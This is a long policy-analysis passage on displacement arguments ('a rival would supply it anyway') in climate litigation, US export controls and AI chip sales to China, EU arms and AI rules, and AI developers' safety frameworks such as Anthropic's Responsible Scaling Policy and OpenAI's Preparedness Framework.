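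In 2024, in a case that older Swiss women brought against their government, the European Court of Human Rights said that a claimant can prove causation by showing that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. She need not show that the harm would have been avoided but for the government's failure. A displacement rate of 0.9 would not defeat a claim under that test, because a tenth of the measure's benefit would remain, though the court might still ask whether the measure was reasonable.

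### Shell and the other sellers

Dutch courts gave the replacement argument more weight when the defendant was a company. In 2021 a district court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its products, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell argued that competitors would take its place. The court was not persuaded that they would fully replace it, and thought that Shell had to do its part in any case.

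In November 2024 the appeal court in The Hague lifted the order. It agreed that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single oil company should cut its customers' emissions. It also doubted that the order would reduce emissions, because Shell sells a great deal of fuel that other companies produce. Shell could comply by selling less of this fuel, and other sellers would then supply it to the same customers.

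This reasoning fits the market models better than it may seem to. When a trader stops reselling petrol, another trader can buy and sell the same oil at little extra cost, so the displacement rate is probably close to 1. Replacing the oil that a company stops pumping requires somebody else to find more and pay to extract it. The appeal court recognised this difference and said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty.

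The ruling is therefore weak support for an oil company that wants to open a field. The difficulty of proof also fell on Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, because it wanted a judge to impose a particular order and it mattered whether that order would achieve anything. West Cumbria Mining, by contrast, wanted permission and had to support its own claim that the mine would do no harm. Milieudefensie took the Shell case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025. Three months later it announced a second case over Shell's new fields, where the argument about other sellers should be harder to make.

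### Norwegian oil

Norway's government has long argued that cutting the country's oil and gas production would do little for the climate, because other countries would produce more. In 2020, Norway's Supreme Court accepted that the net effect was complicated and disputed, and upheld licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea.

Two international courts addressed the subject in 2025. In May the EFTA Court, which interprets European market rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, considered three North Sea fields that the Norwegian government had approved without assessing the emissions from burning their oil and gas. It advised Norway's judges that those emissions are effects of the projects, which is how the British court had treated such emissions in *Finch*.

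In October the European Court of Human Rights ruled against environmental groups that had challenged the Barents Sea licences. It found no violation, because exploration doesn't always lead to production and the government would have to make a further assessment before anyone extracted oil. But it said that the government must make such an assessment in good faith, use the best available science and include the emissions from burning exported fuel. Environmental groups can use this standard to challenge later approvals.

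Neither court calculated how much foreign oil would replace Norway's. A government that has to publish the full emissions can also publish an estimate of the net effect, but it can't use that estimate as a reason to leave out the full emissions.

### What a successful claim would need

The British and European rulings on oil and coal start from a project's full emissions and treat replacement as a further claim. American agencies may now have more freedom to leave out the burning of the fuel, but an agency that relies on replacement still needs a reasonable basis for it. A company or agency that makes the claim should expect to answer four questions:

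| Question | Where the evidence fell short |
|---|---|
| Who would supply the substitute, how much, and at what price? | The Wyoming coal leases |
| Does the estimate include every market that the project would affect? | Liberty, which left out oil use abroad |
| Would the rival produce less, or sell to somebody else? | Whitehaven |
| Is the evidence strong enough for the conclusion drawn from it? | Whitehaven, where partial replacement became a neutral effect |

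None of these judges set a minimum displacement rate. The rate a developer needs depends on what it wants to conclude. A well-supported estimate of 60% could be enough for an official who says that a mine will raise emissions but approves it for its jobs. To claim that the mine will not raise emissions, the official would need a rate close to 100%, or good evidence that the substitute is much dirtier.

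Many AI companies would find the third question awkward. Suppose a developer says its new hosted model is harmless because its users would otherwise use a rival's. Even if all of them switch from the rival, the rival still has its model and can offer the freed computing capacity to other customers at a lower price. The developer would have to show that total use of the rival's model falls, just as West Cumbria Mining had to show that American coal would stay in the ground.

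## Export, arms and AI rules that mention other suppliers

Some governments have set out in advance when the existence of another supplier can affect a decision, what evidence an applicant needs, and what must happen if the evidence is good enough. Courts, by contrast, usually consider substitutes only after somebody has challenged a decision. The United States has had such rules for exports since the 1970s, after American companies complained that customers they could not legally supply were buying the same goods from other countries.

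### Foreign availability

The United States and its allies began restricting sales of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc in 1949. Until the early 1970s, US law let officials restrict a product even if the bloc could easily buy it elsewhere, according to *Export Controls* (1988), an audit by GAO, the office that investigates federal programmes for Congress. In 1977 Congress told presidents to stop restricting such products unless national security required it. The resulting procedure, called foreign availability, is now Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, runs it.

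Anyone may file a claim that a restricted product is available abroad, at any time. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security refuses an exporter a licence on national security grounds, the exporter has 90 days to file a claim about that refusal. Technical committees that advise the Commerce Department can also demand a review, and the Secretary of Commerce can start one without a request.

BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four tests. The country in question must be able to get the product, either by making it or buying it from a third country. The source must be outside American jurisdiction. The product must be of comparable quality, which covers its function, technological approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life. There must be enough of it to make the American restriction ineffective.

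For countries such as China, "enough" means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential. This can differ greatly from the displacement rate for the whole market. For example, a country's armed forces might need 5,000 machines, while its own factories make 8,000 and its civilian companies want another 100,000. The factories can supply less than a tenth of total demand, but that could still count as enough, because the armed forces would have the machines they need without American exports.

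BIS accepts many kinds of evidence, including catalogues, sales receipts, eyewitness reports and samples of the foreign product, but one kind is usually not enough. Spare capacity in a foreign factory counts as evidence of the quantity available abroad, and economists would similarly look at a rival's elasticity of supply. A claimant doesn't have to show that the foreign factory would produce less if Americans were allowed to sell, the point on which the Whitehaven mine's case failed.

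If all four tests are met, the Secretary must lift the national security control or approve the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The president can override this requirement for six months, but the government must negotiate with the supplying country to end the supply while the override is in force. If the talks are progressing, the president can extend the override by up to 12 months, for a maximum of 18. If the talks fail, the government must lift the control.

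The procedure also guards against the gradual loosening of controls that worries critics of marginal-risk arguments. A successful challenge to a refused licence covers only the quantity in that application, and the Secretary may not approve the licence if doing so would itself defeat the control. BIS can reopen any finding when the evidence changes.

### How often claims have succeeded

By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments and finished nine. It lifted controls because of foreign supply in only two cases, one involving saws for cutting silicon wafers and the other a type of infrared detector. In three cases officials decided that the product had never needed a licence, and in four they found that foreign supply did not meet the tests. GAO calculated that the completed cases had taken 16 months on average, compared with the 90 days the law envisaged. Unfinished cases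 had been open for up to 47 months.

The Defense Department caused part of the delay. It often disputed draft findings that a product was available abroad, but had never opposed a finding that one wasn't. GAO thought Commerce was reluctant to publish without Defense's agreement, though Commerce denied this. A few more products passed the tests later in 1987, including some ship propellers.

In 2008 an advisory committee forced BIS to study whether thermal imaging cameras were widely available in China. A separate rule lifted licence requirements for certain cameras going to 36 destinations, and BIS cited the cameras' "emerging availability" worldwide as one reason. This is a looser use of the same argument, since officials can relax a control because of foreign supply without anyone showing that the four tests are met.

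The most recent case in BIS's guide for exporters, *Office of Technology Evaluation*, is from 2014 and 2015. An industry association claimed that Chinese plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into silicon, were already as good as the restricted American ones. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese machine. They agreed with the association less than seven months after it filed its claim. The US government then proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, drop its restriction too.

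That finding covered one generation of machines. In October 2023 the United States placed new restrictions on chipmaking equipment, including some more advanced etching tools. Even a correct finding of foreign availability can have little bearing on the next generation of a technology.

The procedure has fallen out of use, so its few successes are weak evidence that foreign substitutes are rare. Its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. Companies may find it easier to lobby for a new rule than to spend months collecting catalogues. Some products are also exempt. President Clinton excluded encryption products from the procedure when he moved them to the Commerce Department's control list in 1996. In the order, reproduced in the notes to U.S. Code's *Sec. 4604*, he explained that a public review of foreign encryption could reveal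 classified information. The Secretary may still consider foreign supply of these products but can't be compelled to do so.

### Whether refusing chips helps Huawei

AI chips are largely outside the procedure as well. Part 768 applies only to controls imposed for "national security", and BIS reviews exports of advanced AI chips under "regional stability". Officials often cite national security when they defend these controls, but under this legal classification Nvidia can't use Part 768 to demand a ruling on whether Huawei's chips are good enough and plentiful enough to make the controls ineffective.

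A much weaker provision applies to some exports for supercomputers and chip factories. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that the October 2023 rules introduced more favourable treatment for products facing foreign competition. Under the current text, BIS considers an application case by case if a foreign-made product performs the same function and doesn't need a licence under the same section. The provision has no test of quantity, and its "same function" requirement is much easier to meet than one of comparable quality.

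People who want to sell more chips to China argue that every refused order goes to a Chinese company. They say Huawei then earns money to improve its chips, and Chinese programmers learn to write software for them instead of for Nvidia's. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a broader version of this complaint about a plan to license chip exports worldwide, telling the government that the plan was poorly calibrated and risked undermining American leadership (SIA, 2025). In January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended sales of Nvidia's H200 chip on similar grounds, saying that selling it to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

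Opponents reply that Chinese factories can't make enough advanced chips to replace American ones, partly because of restrictions on chipmaking equipment. They add that the Chinese government will support Huawei whatever Washington does. If Huawei would sell every chip it can make either way, Nvidia's chips add to China's computing power without taking business from Huawei.

Both sides could be right about different years. Suppose the United States refuses to sell China 500,000 chips a year. In the first year, Chinese factories are already full and replace none of them. But the guaranteed market encourages investment, so Chinese companies make 100,000 extra chips in the second year, and the extra output grows by 100,000 each year until it replaces all 500,000 in the sixth. By then China has gone without 1.5 million chips, and if the trend continued, it would not make up that shortfall until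 the end of the eleventh year. On these figures, someone who expects the next five years of AI to be decisive would refuse the sale, while someone thinking about who will dominate the chip industry in 2040 might allow it.

If BIS did apply the four tests, Huawei's chips would probably pass the first two, since China makes them and Huawei is outside American jurisdiction. Quality would be harder to judge, because the chips' usefulness depends on their memory, their software and how well thousands of them work together. Whether the quantity is sufficient would depend on the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to restrict China's armed forces, domestic supply could be sufficient, because they might need only a small fraction of the country's chips. Domestic supply is almost certainly insufficient if the purpose is to limit how much computing power Chinese companies have for training advanced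 models.

### The licensing decisions of 2025 and 2026

American policy changed several times without a finding of this kind. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to make it legal to sell in China. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. A government that takes a share of the revenue has an interest in approving sales, as Queensland does with its coal royalties.

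BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers exports to China of the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case, if the exporter meets a list of conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them.
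- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

The exporter has to prove that Americans have enough chips, but none of these conditions concerns what a Chinese buyer could get from Huawei. The requirement is sensible, but it has no bearing on whether refusing a licence would be futile. Part 768, by contrast, requires evidence about foreign supply. The displacement argument helped to justify the H200 policy, but nobody has to prove it to get a licence.

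The January rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Shanghai company would therefore have some chance of approval for H200s for a data centre in China, but its subsidiary in Malaysia would probably be refused.

### Renting the chips that China could not buy

Chinese companies had also found a way to use the chips they couldn't buy, by renting them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as sales to China fell. In these cases, refusing the sale sent the American chips to another country, and Chinese customers used them over the internet.

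The United States could act on this kind of displacement because it still had authority over the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Data centres already serving them have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it now requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will end up with somebody else.

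The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips need to communicate closely, but it could work well for answering users' questions.

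The rule's legal basis is disputed. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already covered rented computing. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this. If a court struck the rule down, Chinese companies could go back to renting computing capacity.

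Even if the rule survives, it closes only the routes that depend on American technology. Chinese companies can still turn to Huawei, so the rule makes the argument about Chinese chipmakers more important. Before November, a refusal to sell mainly changed where Chinese companies used Nvidia's chips. A refusal may now have a larger effect on how many Chinese chips they buy.

### Arms refusals that follow the buyer

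European Union members license their own arms exports, so a buyer whom one country refuses can try another. Under a common position they adopted in 2008, a government that refuses a licence must tell the others and explain why. If another member wants to approve an "essentially identical" sale within three years, it must first consult the government that refused. If it still approves the sale, it must give that government a detailed explanation.

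Under the American procedure, the existence of a rival supplier is a reason to stop refusing a sale, whereas in Europe one country's refusal gives rival suppliers a reason to hesitate. Suppose a buyer turned down by one country can apply to four others, each with a 50% chance of saying yes. The chance that at least one agrees is 94%, so the first country's refusal prevents the sale 6% of the time. If consultation cuts each country's chance of agreeing to 20%, the chance that at least one agrees falls to 59%, and the first refusal prevents the sale 41% of the time.

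Under the common position, governments may also consider how a sale would affect their economies and industries, but this must not affect how they apply the eight agreed criteria, which include the buyer's respect for human rights and the risk that it will pass the weapons on. A country therefore can't justify a sale that fails the criteria by saying that its factories would lose the order to a competitor.

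Each member still makes the final decision. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany suspended arms exports to Saudi Arabia while France continued them. The rule also can't bind suppliers outside the EU, such as the United States or South Korea.

Germany had more influence over sales that needed its parts. Britain wanted to sell Saudi Arabia 48 Eurofighter Typhoons, which several countries build together, and Germany held up the sale until January 2024. The United States has similar leverage through a rule that extends its licensing to some chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept this rule worldwide in November. A refusal is most likely to be effective when the refusing country also controls something the substitute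 supplier needs.

AI developers could apply the consultation rule to customers, if not to models. A company that bans someone for trying to design a pathogen could tell its competitors, who would review the case before accepting the same person. But this wouldn't stop that person from using open-weight models, which don't require anyone's permission.

### Public information in California and New York

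California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

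California's definition leaves out risks from information a model gives its users if that information is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data.) A developer can therefore disregard instructions that anybody could find in a library or on a website, but not instructions that are otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot, even if the rival's weights are free to download. In effect, California measures risk against what people could find without AI, so the baseline stays the same when a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

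The meaning of "substantially similar form" can be disputed. The facts needed for a weapon may be scattered across a hundred scientific papers. A model that puts them in order and corrects the reader's mistakes gives more help than the papers do, and it would be hard to call that the same form. The wording may also leave a loophole, because someone could post a chatbot's answer on a website, which is then a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack by itself.

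SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so the exclusion limits what they have to assess and disclose. The developer makes the first judgement about whether information is already public, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks the law.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It had no exclusion for public information like the one in California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's definitions and appear to have added the exclusion, which would give the two states the same baseline.

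### Open models in the EU's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It treats other models very differently from the way SB 53 does. Developers who sign it promise to protect their most capable models from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing an exempt model because a more capable one is already available for free.

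*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the AI-testing non-profit METR wrote for developers, requires strong security for any model that is "not inferior" to an open one. A model that only equals the best open model therefore still needs protection. The exemption for inferior models needs no test of quantity, because a public file can be copied without limit. Quality is harder to judge, since one model may be worse than an open rival at programming and better at biology. A cautious developer would compare them on each dangerous skill and claim the exemption only if its model was behind on all of them.

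The code has no such exemption for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring how people use it. The drafters may therefore have meant to allow the comparison only for security. But the code also asks developers to set their own definition of acceptable risk, and a developer might take a competitor's model into account in that definition. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers seem to be allowed to compare themselves with open models when deciding on security, but that it is less clear whether they may do so for safety.

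There is a good reason to treat security against theft differently from safety measures. When a better model is available for free, there is little reason to steal a worse one. But safety measures also protect ordinary users from accidents, which a free model elsewhere does not prevent.

Another part of the code does let a developer do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. METR's template would then let the developer go without outside evaluators. But the reference model's own risks generally have to be acceptable, so a developer generally can't justify less testing by comparing its model to a competitor's unsafe one. This comparison resembles the European transport rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones.

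### Open weights in American federal policy

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, reported on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. It assessed their marginal risks and benefits compared with closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that point, and recommended that the government monitor the marginal risks and be ready to act if they grew.

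That report is now mainly of historical interest. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that led to it, and in July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models.

The Biden administration also issued its AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. The rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It exempted open weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release would have removed more closed models from control, without any claimant, hearing or inspection. BIS never enforced the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026 and removed the entry for model weights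 from the export control list.

### Who decides, and whether the decision can change

| Rule | Who decides | What counts as evidence | Whether the decision can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 768 | Secretary of Commerce, unless the president overrides | Foreign source, availability, quality and quantity | BIS can reopen a finding |
| H200 exports | BIS, case by case | American supply, sales limits and laboratory tests | BIS can refuse future licences |
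| EU arms exports | Each member state, after consultation | Another member's refusal in the past three years | Each new application needs a decision |
| SB 53 | The developer, with enforcement by the attorney general | Similar information from a public source other than a foundation model | The developer can reassess, but information rarely stops being public |
| EU code, security | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | A more capable model that anyone can download | A more capable new model loses the exemption |

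Under the export rules, the decision is made by an official who doesn't profit directly from the sale, although the revenue share on chips makes this less clear-cut. Under the AI rules, the company that wants to release the model makes the first judgement, so the choice of evidence matters more. Under the EU code, an outsider can download the open model and repeat the comparison. A company that relied on a rival's closed model would be asking regulators to trust its account of a system that neither the company nor the regulators could fully inspect.

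Reversing a decision also helps less for some products than for others. If BIS decides that Huawei's chips were not a real substitute, it can stop further H200 shipments, and the chips already in China will gradually become obsolete. A developer that wrongly claims the security exemption can strengthen its defences later, but it can't recover weights that have already been stolen.

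## How AI developers write the argument into their safety policies

A clause about competitors in a developer's safety framework shows when the company expects to use the displacement argument. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a framework, including the six that Williams and colleagues found had compared themselves with rivals. Anthropic's approach has changed the most, from a narrow exception for emergencies to a principle behind the whole policy.

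### From an emergency exception to a small increment

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its if-then commitments required Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. The company could loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only after consulting governments.

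That exception is closer to self-defence than to the displacement argument. Anthropic could relax its rules because its own model might help stop the bad actor, and a model that merely made things no worse would not have qualified.

In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a broader clause, which applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because the extra risk attributable to it would be small. The clause no longer required that Anthropic's model help against the rival. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

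Restraint was still the default in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy. In the current policy's list of past changes, Anthropic describes that version as keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". To depart from that commitment, the company had to identify a particular rival whose AI development had outpaced the rival's own precautions.

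### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

Anthropic removed that default in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't. The new version separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

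The difference is largest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such systems make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing them. The company itself promises to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central records of its AI development and test its safeguards more rigorously. It could keep these promises without meeting the standard it recommends.

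Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for the change. In the policy itself, it described a collective action problem in which, if some developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and those that paused would lose their ability to do safety research. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on practical difficulties. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had hoped that clear evidence of danger would prompt governments to act, but they had moved slowly. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described its highest level of protection against theft, designed to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

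Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason to stop if it couldn't build a safeguard it needed, so the practical difficulties alone can't justify the change. To conclude that it should carry on, Anthropic also needs the displacement argument, the claim that stopping would leave the world no safer, or less safe.

The same post also contains evidence against the argument. Within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, which Anthropic counts as one of the policy's successes. If one company's promises lead its rivals to make similar ones, its restraint can limit what they do. Companies may also follow each other in loosening their promises. Google DeepMind added a reference to competitors' behaviour in February 2025 and OpenAI did so in April, after Anthropic had broadened its own clause. The order of events doesn't prove imitation in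 either case, but it would be inconsistent to count only the first as evidence of influence.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on, and called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin also criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing costly decisions the company had made anyway, including aggressively filtering biology questions and delaying Claude Mythos.

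Those decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. They are less useful for predicting whether it will do so next time, which is what a rival needs to know in an assurance game. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but every developer has that freedom, so a rival learns little from the clarification.

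### What Anthropic means by marginal risk analysis

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company assesses the absolute risk that remains from each main threat after its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve the report.

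Anthropic must add more if it finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly through "marginal risk analysis". It defines this as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It then has to cover four further subjects:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
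- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or developing more capable ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust's members can choose most of Anthropic's directors.

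The word "unavoidably" may not fit every risk that rivals create. Nobody can now avoid the risk from an open model that people have already downloaded, but the risk from a rival's next model may depend partly on what Anthropic does, if the rival is learning from Anthropic's models or hurrying to catch up. The definition would be more demanding if Anthropic had to show which of its rivals' risks it couldn't influence.

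Publishing the comparison would still be better than appealing to competitors without explanation. Outsiders could check it against what they know about the other models, much as objectors to the Whitehaven mine examined the company's evidence on American coal. However, Anthropic doesn't have to estimate how much of the harm would occur without its model.

The company also decides for itself whether the conditions apply. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, presumably including whether a comparison with rivals played a major or minor role. If the role was minor, the officer and the chief executive can approve the report themselves. A company that rates the industry's risk as low avoids the extra requirements, which gives it a reason to prefer the lower of two plausible ratings.

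Outside review is also limited. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much information that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. But since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review at any time. Anthropic also shares the complete text of the report with at least 200 employees, who could object if they thought a comparison was misleading.

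### When Anthropic would wait for its competitors

An appendix to the policy explains when other companies' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to do more. Anthropic's two promises to delay in the appendix apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

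| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Match or exceed their overall precautions, with a delay if necessary |
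| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily with a delay |
| At least one has such a model, or soon will, without strong precautions | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row describes the situation in which a developer is most likely to use the displacement argument. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row. The first row is more useful because if Anthropic were eight months ahead and needed a year to make its model safe, it would wait up to eight months, and defenders could prepare during that time.

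The change in the burden of proof may matter more than any single promise. Before February 2026, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if it had evidence that a rival was careless. Now it has to delay only if there is evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. As a result, when nobody outside a rival company knows what it is building, Anthropic is no longer bound as it was under the old policy. In the Australian coal cases, too, the side that had to predict other producers' behaviour usually lost.

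Neither promise to delay has applied so far, because Anthropic doesn't think it has a highly capable model. In one of its tests, models try to find the causes of technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. Its strongest internal model succeeded on 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff.

### OpenAI's five conditions

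OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It applied if another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" ability in a dangerous field, such as biology, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements in that field, but only if it:

- rigorously confirmed that this had happened;
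- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledged the change publicly;
- kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- shared information to support that last claim.

These conditions were stricter than Anthropic's at the time. Anthropic had also promised to be open about the overall risk, but it had not promised to remain more careful than the rival it was citing.

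Being more careful than the worst competitor is a weak requirement by itself. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50%. If each receives 1,000 such requests a month, 550 get through (50 + 500). OpenAI could block only 55% and still be the stricter company, but 950 requests would get through, 73% more than before.

The second condition ought to rule that out. It would allow the change if nearly all the attackers had already moved to the rival. With 1,990 requests going to the rival and 10 to OpenAI, the same cut would raise the number that got through by only 0.4%. So OpenAI would need to know how many attackers still preferred its own model, which it couldn't learn from its competitor's release.

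### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Four other companies referred to existing models or tools more briefly. The table gives the versions that Williams and colleagues examined in October 2025.

| Developer and date of policy | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | The recommended level of security |
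| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous ability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a danger threshold |

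Google DeepMind and OpenAI can use the comparison to lower the safeguards on a model they have already found dangerous. The other three companies use it to help decide whether to call a model dangerous at all. Outsiders may find this second use harder to notice, because a model that never reaches the threshold triggers no safeguards for the company to relax.

Meta's policy sets the strictest test of added danger. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without it. This is the but-for test, which would clear both of Parfit's gunmen. If two models could each help a terrorist make the same weapon, neither uniquely enables the attack, because the terrorist could use the other. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

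Microsoft's baseline includes open-weight models, which are good evidence of what attackers can already get, but it rises each time another company, such as Meta, releases a more capable open-weight model. Amazon's baseline would rise much more slowly if "existing tools" meant only tools such as search engines, though the phrase could also cover other AI models.

In the February 2025 version of its safety policy, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but continued to argue that some precautions are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry takes them.

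This argument is reasonable for theft, because a thief who wants a certain ability can steal it from whichever company is easiest to rob. But the better-protected company can still increase the risk by relaxing its security. Suppose thieves have a 30% chance of stealing one company's model and a 5% chance of stealing another's equally capable model, and the two attempts are independent. The chance that they get at least one is 33.5%. If the second company lowers its security to match the first, the chance rises to 51%. The second company's security makes no difference to whether thieves obtain the ability only if the first model is certain to leak or is already public.

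### Three things a developer would have to verify

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their 2025 clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve less when an equally capable model lacks them. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable. Safeguards take time and money, and a company might fairly ask why it should take precautions that don't make the world appreciably safer. But Williams and colleagues identify three steps a company would have to get right, and note that the published frameworks don't explain how to carry them out.

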